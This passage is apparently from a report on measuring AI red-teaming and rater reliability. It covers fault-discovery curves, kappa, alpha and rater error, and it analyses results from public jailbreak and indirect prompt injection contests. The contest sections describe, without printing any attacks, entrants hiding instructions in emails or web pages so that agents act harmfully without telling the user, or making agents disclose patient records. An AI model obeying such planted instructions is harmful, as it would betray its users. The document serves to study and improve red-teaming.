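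Nielsen and Landauer argue that one curve can still describe problems of mixed difficulty because the sum of Poisson processes is also a Poisson process. This is true of the total number of reports, including repeats, but not of the number of distinct problems. The close fit is better evidence for their formula than this argument.

The formula also gives a way to estimate how many faults remain. If Found(1) is the average number that one person finds, and Found(2) is the average number of distinct faults that a pair finds, then

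λ = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1) and N = Found(1)/λ

Suppose single red-teamers find 10 faults on average and pairs find 17. Then λ is 0.3 and N is about 33, so a team of five would probably miss five or six faults. The estimate is unreliable when it is based on very small teams. In the usability studies, its standard deviation was 21 percent of the number of problems found in the whole study when it used data from four people, and 9 percent when it used data from six. The estimate also covers only the faults that this kind of red-teamer can find. Data from the non-specialists at the bank would have led a manager to conclude that the system had about 12 problems.

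A simpler warning sign is a large share of problems that only one person finds, because the next person will then probably find more. Fifteen people who tried out a large package of office software ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person each. The fitted curve put the total at 166. A red team can use its existing reports to count how many problems only one person found.

The curve may have the same shape for AI red-teaming as for usability testing, but there is no reason to expect the same λ. A jailbreak may require an attack that nobody has thought of, whereas a confusing menu is in plain view, so λ is probably much lower for the faults that worry developers most.

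### When another red-teamer is worth the money

The value of adding one more person is the number of new faults they can be expected to find, multiplied by the value of finding a fault. Under the simple formula, person number i finds Nλ(1 − λ)ⁱ⁻¹ new faults on average. Nielsen and Landauer considered a medium-large software project with 41 problems, a λ of 0.31, a benefit of $15,000 per problem found and a cost of $600 per evaluator. The sixteenth evaluator is just worth hiring because they find about 0.049 new problems on average, worth $729, but the seventeenth adds only $503, which is less than the $600 they cost.

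They also estimate that about four evaluators give the best return per dollar. Since fixes often introduce new problems, they suggest testing early versions less thoroughly and testing again after each redesign. AI developers have a similar reason to spread their red-teaming over several versions instead of doing it all on one.

If λ, the probability that each person finds a given fault, is only 0.02 and the other numbers stay the same, hiring is worthwhile up to the 150th red-teamer. Large pools make most sense when each member finds few faults but has some chance of finding any of them.

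These costs exclude triage, the work of reading what the red-teamers send in. If triage adds $600 per person, the best pool size falls from 16 to 14 when λ is 0.31, and from 150 to 116 when λ is 0.02.

### Duplicates and false reports

That calculation treats triage as a fixed cost per person, but the number of reports staff must read for each new fault rises steeply as the pool grows. Suppose a model has 50 faults, and each red-teamer finds each fault with probability 0.1 and also submits three mistaken reports. Each person then submits eight reports on average, five of them valid.

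| Red-teamers | Reports to read | Distinct faults | Duplicates | Mistaken reports | Reports per distinct fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 160 | 44 | 56 | 60 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 400 | 50 | 200 | 150 | 8.0 |

Going from 20 red-teamers to 50 adds 240 reports and about six new faults. At half an hour per report, that is 120 hours of reading, or about 20 hours for each new fault. This may be worth the time if one of the six would have helped somebody make a weapon, but not if all six are rude jokes.

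The extra reports also cause delay. A triage team that handles 20 reports a day will need four days to get through the smallest pool's reports and 20 days for the largest pool's, which may be after the release. The developer can reduce the delay by grouping similar reports automatically, but a person still has to judge the unusual ones, which are the most likely to describe something new.

The newcomers in this example are as careful as the people already there. If a developer lowers its entry standards to grow the pool, λ will probably fall and the number of mistaken reports per person will rise, so the results will be worse than those in the table.

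### When red-teamers copy each other

Independence is a strong assumption for people who read the same forums. Suppose the 100 novices belong to ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group uses the same method, so they all succeed or all fail together. Each person still has a 0.02 chance of finding the fault, but the pool now makes only ten independent attempts. Its chance of finding the fault is therefore 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, down from 87 percent.

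People can also learn from copying. If sharing raised each group's chance from 0.02 to 0.1, the ten groups would find the fault 65 percent of the time. Sharing would have to make the novices about nine times as likely to succeed for the pool to match 100 people working independently at their original level. A gain that large is conceivable, since one good idea may make a hopeless attacker dangerous, but a developer shouldn't assume it.

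An organiser can also improve on independent searching by dividing up the work. Suppose a fault lies in one of two areas, and two red-teamers each have time to search one area thoroughly. If they choose at random, both will pick the wrong area a quarter of the time. If the organiser gives them different areas, one of them is certain to find the fault. A small team that divides up a list of areas may cover more than a large crowd whose members all start with the same trick.

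### Agreement beyond chance

Red-teamers can often demonstrate what they found, but evaluators can rarely prove that a score is right. Developers therefore compare raters with one another, and the obvious measure is the percentage of outputs on which two raters agree.

That percentage can be high by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel of doctors who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on between 60 and 82.5 percent of cases. If two doctors each called 80 percent of the cases appropriate at random, they would both say "appropriate" in 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "inappropriate" in 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 percent.

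In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. It applies when two raters sort the same items into categories, such as safe and harmful.

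### Why rare harms lower kappa

Most outputs of a commercial chatbot are harmless, which makes kappa hard to interpret. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs.

| | B says safe | B says harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 90 | 4 |
| A says harmful | 4 | 2 |

Two raters agree on 92 of 100 outputs, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.92. Each rater calls 94 outputs safe and 6 harmful, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), which is about 0.29.

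Now suppose half the outputs are harmful. The raters agree that 46 are safe and 46 are harmful, and they disagree on the other eight, with each rater calling four of them harmful. Raw agreement is still 92 percent, but pₑ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84.

The low kappa in the first case partly reflects a real problem. B agreed about only two of the six outputs that A called harmful, and a developer looking for harmful outputs cares far more about those six than about the 90 easy ones. But the low kappa doesn't show that these raters are less skilled than a pair with a kappa of 0.84.

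Suppose two raters each correctly judge 95 percent of harmful outputs and 95 percent of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5 percent of outputs, whatever share of the outputs is harmful. Kappa, however, will be 0.81 if half the outputs are harmful, 0.45 if 5 percent are, and 0.14 if 1 percent are. A developer that makes its model safer can therefore expect kappa to fall even if the raters are as good as before. When 1 percent of outputs are harmful, only about one in six of those a rater calls harmful actually is, so each of those judgements needs a second look, even with raters this accurate.

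Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti discussed such oddities in 1990, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen’s Kappa* examines them further. *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) proposes AC1, an alternative to kappa that is more stable when agreement is high. AC1 is about 0.91 for the 100 outputs above, even though the raters disagree about most of the outputs that either of them called harmful. A developer can give readers more information by publishing the whole table, or at least by reporting agreement separately for safe and harmful outputs. It can also give raters a test set with extra harmful examples, as long as it doesn't present the resulting kappa as the figure for ordinary traffic.

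### Where the customary thresholds come from

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). A value from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered these labels as benchmarks for discussing one example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

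In the example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the records of 218 patients and sorted them into four categories by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients (kappa of about 0.21) and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients (kappa of about 0.30).

The disagreements were systematic. Of the 149 Winnipeg cases, the Winnipeg neurologist called 84 certain, while the New Orleans neurologist called only 44 certain. They were applying different standards of certainty, which calibration might have fixed. A developer that saw only a "fair" kappa would miss this and might replace the raters when it needed to clarify the rubric.

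Another statistician, Douglas Altman, later kept the same divisions but renamed some of them, so "almost perfect" became "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints the two scales side by side and warns that they are of limited help in judging what an assessment means clinically.

The thresholds work even less well for comparing AI evaluations, because they don't account for how common each category is. Agreement between the two equally skilled raters described above would fall from "almost perfect" to "moderate" to "slight" as harmful outputs became rarer. A better test is how often the developer's decision would change if a different rater had scored the outputs. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to pick the better of two very different models, but not to decide whether to ban a customer.

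### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That suits categories with no natural order, but many evaluators give scores from 1 to 5, where 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. Large projects also have more than two raters, and few raters see every output.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle all of this. It originated in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and images, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

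α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same output. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the scores were unrelated to the outputs. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. For categories, the distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference.

Suppose two raters score three answers, one giving 1, 3 and 5 and the other 2, 3 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so Dₒ is their average, 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six scores is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. Cohen's kappa for the same scores is only 0.25, because the raters matched exactly on one answer out of three. Alpha describes these scores better, because the raters put the answers in the same order and never differed by more than a point.

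Alpha does not solve the problem of rare harms. For the 100 outputs in the earlier table it is also about 0.29.

The intraclass correlation is a family of coefficients for numerical scores. These coefficients basically divide the variance from real differences between outputs by the total variance, which also includes the raters' errors. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article about software for computing alpha, includes a derivation showing that alpha with squared differences is closely related to the intraclass correlation. A developer can use the intraclass correlation to separate the sources of error or predict how reliable an average of several raters would be.

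Reliability is a ratio, so it falls when the outputs are all about equally good, even if the raters' errors are no larger than before. This helps explain the physicians' unreliable rankings in *DischargeBench*.

A developer also has to choose the right version of the intraclass correlation. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six versions to the same scores, given by four judges to six targets, and got results from 0.17 to 0.91. The judges ranked the targets similarly but differed a great deal in strictness, so the reliability of a single judge is 0.71 if differences in strictness don't matter and 0.29 if they do.

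Differences in strictness matter in a typical large evaluation project, where each rater scores a different batch and the developer combines all the scores, so 0.29 is the appropriate figure. Shrout and Fleiss point out that researchers can remove the effect of strictness by making the comparison separately for each judge and then combining the differences. For example, an AI developer could give every rater outputs from both the old and new models. A rater who takes a point off everything then lowers both models' scores equally, and the difference between them stays the same.

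### How averaging helps

A single rater may be too unreliable even after good training, and the usual remedy is to average several. Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out the effect in adjacent papers in a 1910 issue of *The British Journal of Psychology*, according to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. If ρ (rho) is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

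R = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a single-rater reliability of 0.4, five raters reach 2/2.6, or about 0.77. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, five raters reach only 0.56, and it takes 14 to pass 0.77. The number of raters needed for a target reliability R is

k = R(1 − ρ)/(ρ(1 − R))

rounded up to a whole number. Under this formula a rater with a reliability of 0.4 is worth 2.67 raters with a reliability of 0.2. The weaker raters are the cheaper choice only if each one costs less than about 37 percent as much, including the cost of recruiting and supervising them.

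Reliability gains shrink as the panel grows. If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, going from one rater to five raises the panel's reliability by 0.37, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.10. The second five raters would often be more useful scoring other outputs.

The average of many ratings can be much more reliable than a single rater's judgment. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but the reliability of a single observer was below 0.30. The researcher did not report the second figure and then drew conclusions about single observers. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested a rubric using the average ratings of a 30-person panel and then sent each output to one rater. It should report the reliability for the number of raters it will use.

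### Errors that raters share

The Spearman–Brown formula requires the raters' errors to be independent. Critics, including Brown, challenged that kind of assumption from the start. Brown argued that measurement errors are not really random and tried to show it with data. According to Traub, Spearman replied that an investigator who found linked errors should design a better experiment. Spearman acknowledged in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910) the complaint that discrepancies between measurements in psychology often aren't "accidental".

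The effect of linked errors is easy to calculate. Let σ² (sigma squared) be the variance of one rater's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. When k raters average their scores, the variance of the average error has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by k². This simplifies to

Variance of the average = σ²[(1 − r)/k + r]

As k grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks but the second, r, stays the same, so the variance never falls below rσ² however many raters the developer hires.

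Suppose one rater's scores are typically off by one point on a ten-point scale, so σ is 1, and the correlation between raters' errors, r, is 0.2. The typical error of the average, which is the square root of its variance, is 0.60 points with five raters, 0.53 with ten and 0.46 with 100. Adding more raters can't bring it below about 0.45. If the errors were independent, 100 raters would bring it down to 0.10.

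A pool of k raters with correlation r does as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 raters are worth fewer than five independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that, for dependent information sources in general, the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

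A developer can't detect the floor from the raters' scores alone. In the example with 100 raters, scores for one output would have a standard deviation of about 0.89. A statistician who assumed the raters were independent would divide that by the square root of 100 and report a standard error of 0.09. The true standard error is 0.46, five times as large. The published confidence interval would keep narrowing as the developer hired more raters, long after the score had stopped getting much more accurate.

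Measures of agreement can improve because raters share a bias. If every rater gives an extra point to answers that sound confident, the scores of those answers rise together and the raters agree more closely. The intraclass correlation treats this shared preference as a real difference between the outputs. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to that correlation, then gives a high reliability for scores that partly measure tone.

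Majority votes have the same weakness. If each rater has an independent 70 percent chance of being right about an output, a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time. But if the output is misleading and each rater has only a 40 percent chance, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of five is then right 32 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent.

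Some shared errors do little damage. If all the raters score half a point too high, both versions of a model get the same extra half point, and the comparison between them is still right. A shared preference for confident answers does more harm, because the new version may score higher for sounding more confident even if it is no more accurate. Scoring thousands more outputs doesn't remove that error.

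Recruiting raters who make different mistakes can lower the floor on the average's error. With 100 raters from one background and an error correlation of 0.2, the typical error of the average is 0.46. It falls to 0.33 if half of them are replaced with people from another background who are just as accurate and just as similar to each other, but whose errors are unrelated to the first group's. The gain would be smaller in practice because two real groups usually share some errors. Even so, 50 people with a different outlook could easily improve the scores more than another thousand of the same kind.

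To estimate r, a developer needs outputs whose correct scores it knows with some confidence, such as well-chosen gold items. Models that weight raters by estimated accuracy also need such outputs if they would otherwise infer accuracy from agreement, because they may then give the most weight to raters who share the common mistake.

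## Evidence from competitions on how skill is spread

Several organisers have published records of large groups attacking AI models, and in most of these records a small minority of participants produced most of the results. That minority may be more skilled than everyone else, or they may just have spent more time. A developer needs to know which, because if the leaders mostly work longer, paying ordinary red-teamers to continue might work as well as searching for rare talent.

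Each person's total is the product of two numbers:

successes = attempts × successes per attempt

The number of attempts a person makes mostly reflects effort. Their success rate is a better measure of skill, but it also depends on luck and on how hard a target they chose.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

In an early Anthropic test, 324 crowd workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that about 50 of them made about 80 percent of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for the others. The models were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are of historical interest only, but later contests show the same lopsided pattern.

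Pay explains some of it. Most of the workers came from MTurk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations they completed. Better attacks earned nothing extra, so workers could earn more only by completing more conversations. Some reused one template with different words filled in, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to this incentive. Such a worker could rank among the most prolific without being skilled at attacking the model.

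The researchers therefore also estimated how effective each worker was, using a linear mixed model. In its simplest form, a model of this kind assumes that

score = overall average + effect of the AI model + effect of the worker + random error

A separate AI model rated how harmless each answer was. Ganguli and colleagues scored each conversation by its lowest rating, so a low score meant the worker had drawn out something harmful. Anthropic assigned workers to AI models at random and did not tell them which one they had, so nobody could look effective by picking an easy target.

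A mixed model also allows for luck by pulling each worker's estimate towards the average, most strongly for those with few attempts. If lasting differences between workers account for a tenth of the variation in scores, the estimate for someone who has made five attacks will be only 36 percent as far from the average as their observed mean score. For someone who has made 620, it will be 99 percent as far.

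Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective. This is better evidence of unequal skill than the 80 percent figure because it concerns the quality of attacks, not their number. It is not a pure measure of skill, though, because workers chose their own topics and some topics were easier than others. Each extra answer in a conversation was also another chance of a low score, so patient workers could appear more skilled. The rating model had also learned from the workers' own choices of the more harmful of two answers, so the busiest workers probably had the most influence on the standard used to score everyone.

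People didn't agree well on what counted as a success. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack on the same five-point scale the attacker had used. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 for the three reviewers and the attacker together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The last increase is small, but it suggests that attackers judged their work by a slightly different standard than the reviewers did. If some attackers rate themselves more generously than others, a ranking based on self-reported success will partly reflect that difference.

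The dataset had gaps despite its size. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in it that used the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that do not appear in it. The staff knew the models well, and there is no record of how long they spent, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Even so, a few insiders found types of attack that 324 people had missed in nearly 39,000 attempts, which is hard to explain by effort alone.

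None of this helps recruiters recognise effective workers in advance. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so the researchers couldn't compare workers' effectiveness with their education or other characteristics.

### A contest with a ceiling

Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, runs public red-teaming contests on its Arena website. In its Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, held in March and April 2025, entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 language models, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

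*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the entrants as "expert red teamers", but the contest did not require any expertise. Zou told an audience of researchers in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that "anyone can join", and there were prizes for people who had never broken a model before. According to the paper, almost 2,000 people took part. On average, each made about 900 attempts and had about 31 successes.

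The leaders were far above that average. Gray Swan (2025) ranked entrants by "unique breaks", apparently the number of different combinations of model and forbidden behaviour each person broke. The top five all had 924, and the next five had between 835 and 910. These ten people, about half a percent of the entrants, made at least 14 percent of all successful breaks.

The five leaders tied at 924, almost certainly because that was the maximum score. The contest had 44 forbidden behaviours, and 924 is 44 × 21. Gray Swan doesn't state a maximum, but two of the 22 models joined near the end, so perhaps only 21 counted towards the ranking. If so, all five leaders had elicited every behaviour from every model that counted, and one of them could have been twice as good as another with the same score. Gray Swan used speed to separate them, which is only a partial solution because speed depends on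 free time as well as skill.

The prize money shows differences between entrants that the ranking does not, because Gray Swan also gave prizes for other achievements, such as being the first to break a particular combination. The entrants in first, fourth and fifth place all had 924 breaks, but they won totals of $7,332, $9,262 and $3,659 respectively. The sixth-placed entrant, with 910 breaks, won more than two of the top five did. A developer that wants to discover new faults may learn more from the list of first breaks than from the overall ranking.

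Gray Swan's ranking doesn't include the number of attempts each leader made, but the leaders probably succeeded more often than average. About 3.5 percent of all attempts in the contest succeeded. At that rate, an entrant would need nearly 27,000 attempts to get 924 successes, or about 890 a day for the full 30 days, which is very hard to do by hand.

They may have done so partly by reusing their own attacks. Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often transferred from one model to another, so an entrant with one good attack could try it on all the other models. Noticing this and trying each model in turn takes some skill, but much less than inventing 924 separate attacks.

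Together, the entrants broke all 22 models on all 44 behaviours, or 968 combinations. Any one of the top five could have found about 95 percent of these alone, and so would have been nearly as useful as the whole field for learning which combinations could be broken. But the organisers could not have known in advance who those entrants would be, and the others may have broken the same combinations by different methods, which a developer needs to know about before it can defend against them.

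Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, the contest's main sponsor, offered the top ten finishers fast-tracked job interviews. This is a sensible use of an open contest because it lets an employer watch thousands of people do the work before deciding whom to interview.

The number of people on such a platform can overstate how many testers are available. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile of Gray Swan, says the Arena has about 15,000 users, whom it calls security experts, but far fewer enter any one contest. One regular, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, had taken on more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He told Forbes he started for fun. People who stay for such small rewards must enjoy the work, but they aren't necessarily the most able of those who tried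 it.

### The busiest 50

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the best-documented case of concentrated results. Entrants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and had 8,648 successes. The top 50 entrants accounted for about 88 percent of the attempts, and about the same share of the submissions and of the successes.

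Dziemian and colleagues take this to suggest that "a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influence the results". The figures show that a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence, but not that they were more skilled than the rest. If the same 50 people made 88 percent of the attempts and had 88 percent of the successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else.

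| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 239,000 | 32,600 |
| Successes | 7,610 | 1,040 |
| Attempts per person | 4,780 | 79 |
| Successes per person | 152 | 2.5 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

On these figures, the average member of the top 50 had about 60 times as many successes as the average for everyone else, but also made about 60 times as many attempts, which is more than 200 a day for all three weeks of the contest. The top 50 were also no better at choosing which attempts to submit. Both groups would have submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and about one in eight of those submissions would have passed.

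The calculation depends on the 88 percent figure, which is approximate. If the top 50 actually made 86 percent of the attempts and had 90 percent of the successes, their success rate was about one and a half times everyone else's. A gap of four percentage points makes that much difference because the other 414 people account for a small share of both totals.

The 50 people with the most attempts may also not be the 50 with the most successes. If the lists differ, the busiest 50 had less than 88 percent of the successes, so they did slightly worse per attempt than the field as a whole, and the 50 most successful did slightly better. Either way, a group average can hide large differences between people. Half of the top 50 might have succeeded with 5 percent of their attempts and the other half with 1 percent.

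The other 414 also might not have matched the leaders by continuing. Some may have stopped because they had run out of ideas, while people who were doing well had a reason to go on. Someone with two successes in 79 attempts may have used up the only approach they knew, in which case most of the next 4,700 attempts would have failed. The contest measured only what people did in the time they chose to spend, not what they would have done if paid to stay longer.

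The choice of target also distorts comparisons between entrants, who could switch between 13 AI models and dozens of scenarios. About 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, but only 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. An expert who did twice as well as the average attacker against Opus would succeed 1 percent of the time. A beginner who did half as well as average against Gemini would succeed about 4 percent of the time and would appear four times as skilled as the expert.

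Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each entrant, so no one could start with a model they knew to be weak. But entrants saw their results as they went and could switch to whichever model was easiest to break. They made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus.

Whether the leaders were skilled or just persistent matters to a developer deciding whom to hire, but it hardly matters for the contest's main purpose. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the agency, which helped to analyse the data, values such contests because real attackers keep adapting to their targets. A criminal who spends three weeks on an attack can be as dangerous as a far more skilled one who spends an afternoon.

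### Four people with widely useful attacks

One finding from the same contest does suggest that the skill is rare. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. They found five, and a single person had written all the attacks in each of the first four.

| Scenarios in which the attacks worked | AI models | Attacks in the group | People who wrote them |
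|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

In the first group, one person's attack worked in more than half of the contest's 41 scenarios and against nine of the 13 models, with only small changes in wording. A developer would learn more from that attack than from 63 unrelated tricks that each worked once, because it points to a weakness that many models share.

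But the way the researchers grouped attacks makes it more likely that a group will have a single author. They linked attacks with very similar wording, and one person's attacks tend to be worded alike. If ten entrants had the same idea but expressed it differently, their attacks might not form a group. The four authors may therefore be the people who reused their own wording most, and others may have had ideas that were just as general.

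The four people may also be on the list because they were persistent. An attack counted as widely useful only if somebody had tried it in several scenarios, so an entrant who wrote an equally powerful attack but used it only once would not appear. Even if skill made no difference and each of the four attacks came from a randomly chosen attempt, there would be a 60 percent chance (0.88⁴) that all four people were among the 50 who made the most attempts. Finding them there would therefore be weak evidence of skill. The evidence would be much stronger if one of them had made only a hundred attempts, but Dziemian and colleagues don't report how many attempts these four people made.

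The researchers already have part of a fairer test, because they ran 2,679 selected successful attacks against all the models, including those the attackers hadn't chosen. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked only 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A success against Opus is therefore worth more than a success against Qwen, although each adds one to an entrant's total.

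If the researchers broke these results down by attacker, they could see whose attacks worked on models they weren't written for. That would remove much of the advantage of picking an easy target. They could also run every attack several times. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, which suggests that some of the original successes were lucky, and a person who makes thousands of attempts will have more lucky successes than one who makes a few dozen.

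### Two groups of players, or one?

In September 2025 HackerOne held a ten-day contest with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. It had 11 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal information it was supposed to protect. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes the players' skill as "bimodal", with an elite who solved every task and many others who solved very few.

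Their figures imply the following distribution:

| Tasks solved | Entrants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 287 |
| 1 to 9 | 93 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 11 | 72 |

Bozdemir and colleagues base most of their analysis on the 217 entrants who solved at least one task. The median entrant in this group solved 10 of the 11 tasks. Bozdemir and colleagues also call the distribution "left-skewed", which is the better description because scores cluster near the top and tail off below. The 93 people in the tail solved about five tasks each on average, so "very little" understates what many of them did.

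The scores show a clear second peak only if the 287 people who solved nothing are included. Some of them may have tried for hours and failed, while others may have signed up and never opened a task. Only the scores of people who tried are evidence about skill. Excluding all 287 therefore overstates the skill of the typical person who tried, and including them all understates it. The organisers could have distinguished the two groups by publishing a separate count of people who opened a task but never solved one.

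The peak at the top is partly an effect of the test. Ten of the 11 tasks were in the "easy" category and only the final one was "medium". Many people will get full or nearly full marks on a test like this, even if their abilities follow a bell curve. The contest therefore can't show whether there is an elite among the 72 people who solved everything. Some may have been able to solve 30 harder tasks, while others may have only just finished.

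Among the 217 players who solved at least one task, the median time from first opening a task to first solving one was about 19 minutes. Of these players, 158 succeeded within an hour and only 11 took more than a day. This suggests that basic skill was common among those who solved anything, or quick to pick up. Bozdemir and colleagues instead see a gap between experienced practitioners and newcomers, because 68 players took more than a day to solve their first task. But they measured from the start of the contest, and many of those 68 started late.

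The final task separated players much more sharply. Of the 124 who solved at least ten tasks in total, 73 solved the final one, compared with one of the other 93. This comparison is partly circular because the total includes the final task, so a player who solved exactly nine other tasks is in the stronger group only because they also solved the final one.

The published counts are detailed enough to correct for this circularity. Of the 123 players who solved all ten of the other tasks, 72 (59 percent) also solved the final one, compared with two (2 percent) of the remaining 94. The circularity made almost no difference, and players who solved all the easy tasks were much more likely to solve the hard one.

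Effort may still explain some of the gap. Everyone in the stronger group opened the final task, but only 46 of the 93 people in the weaker group did. Among those who opened it, 59 percent of the stronger group succeeded, compared with 2 percent of the weaker group. Opening a task is a poor measure of effort, since some people may have looked at it on the last evening and given up. But the gap is so large that the groups probably also differed in skill.

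Bozdemir and colleagues also use "players" and "teams" interchangeably, so some entries may have come from several people working together. A team of four could have solved all 11 tasks even if none of its members could have done so alone.

Of the contestants who solved at least one task, nearly all solved the easiest and about a third solved the hardest. This suggests that a large pool of ordinary red-teamers would probably be enough to check for easy-to-find weaknesses, but for harder ones a developer would have to find people as skilled as that third, or train more people to that level.

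### Equal time and repeat performances

An organiser could better separate skill from effort by giving everyone the same amount of time. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* comes close to this design. All 20 participants had a 45-minute session, and only one stopped early. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

The sessions were too short to reveal much about individual skill. Participants made about four attempts each, and 63 percent of attempts succeeded. If all 20 people had been equally skilled and made four attempts each, chance alone would have given about three of them four successes and about three of them one or none. With 100 attempts each, chance would rarely move anybody's success rate by more than ten percentage points. But at the pace of this study, 100 attempts would take a person more than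 18 hours.

Besides giving participants equal time, the organiser has to control which targets they work on. OpenAI assigned each worker's targets in its study of conflicting instructions, but it published the results by system rather than by person.

Even a larger event can't show how skill is spread unless the organisers publish results for each participant. The attendance figure for the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, one of six case studies in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), shows how many people were willing to try but not how they differed in skill.

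The most convincing evidence would come from following the same people across events. If a contest's rankings reflect lasting skill, the leaders should do well again with new targets, but many will fall back towards the average if the rankings reflect luck or how much free time people had that month.

Humane Intelligence ran two linked events in 2024 that could have tested this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a virtual qualifier that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They attacked three language models in everyday roles, for example by trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person at a security conference in October.

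The second event was not designed to test the first, and the organisers didn't invite any low scorers, so there was nobody to compare the team with, even if its work was excellent. An organiser could fix this by adding a few people chosen at random from the rest of the field and not telling the judges who had qualified.

The result would show how useful a qualifier is. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 30 of 457 will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the two events is 0.8, they should average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean the second time, and the qualifier would be an excellent way to choose a team. If the correlation is 0.3, they would average only about 0.6 above, and the developer would have turned away many people who were just as good. Real contest scores are more lopsided than a bell curve, but a higher correlation would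 still make the qualifier more useful.

Gray Swan may be able to estimate this correlation from its existing records, if its users keep the same accounts from one contest to the next. It could start with a single contest by splitting the targets into two halves of equal difficulty and checking whether the people with the highest success rates on one half also had the highest on the other.

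## Experts and general workers compared as evaluators

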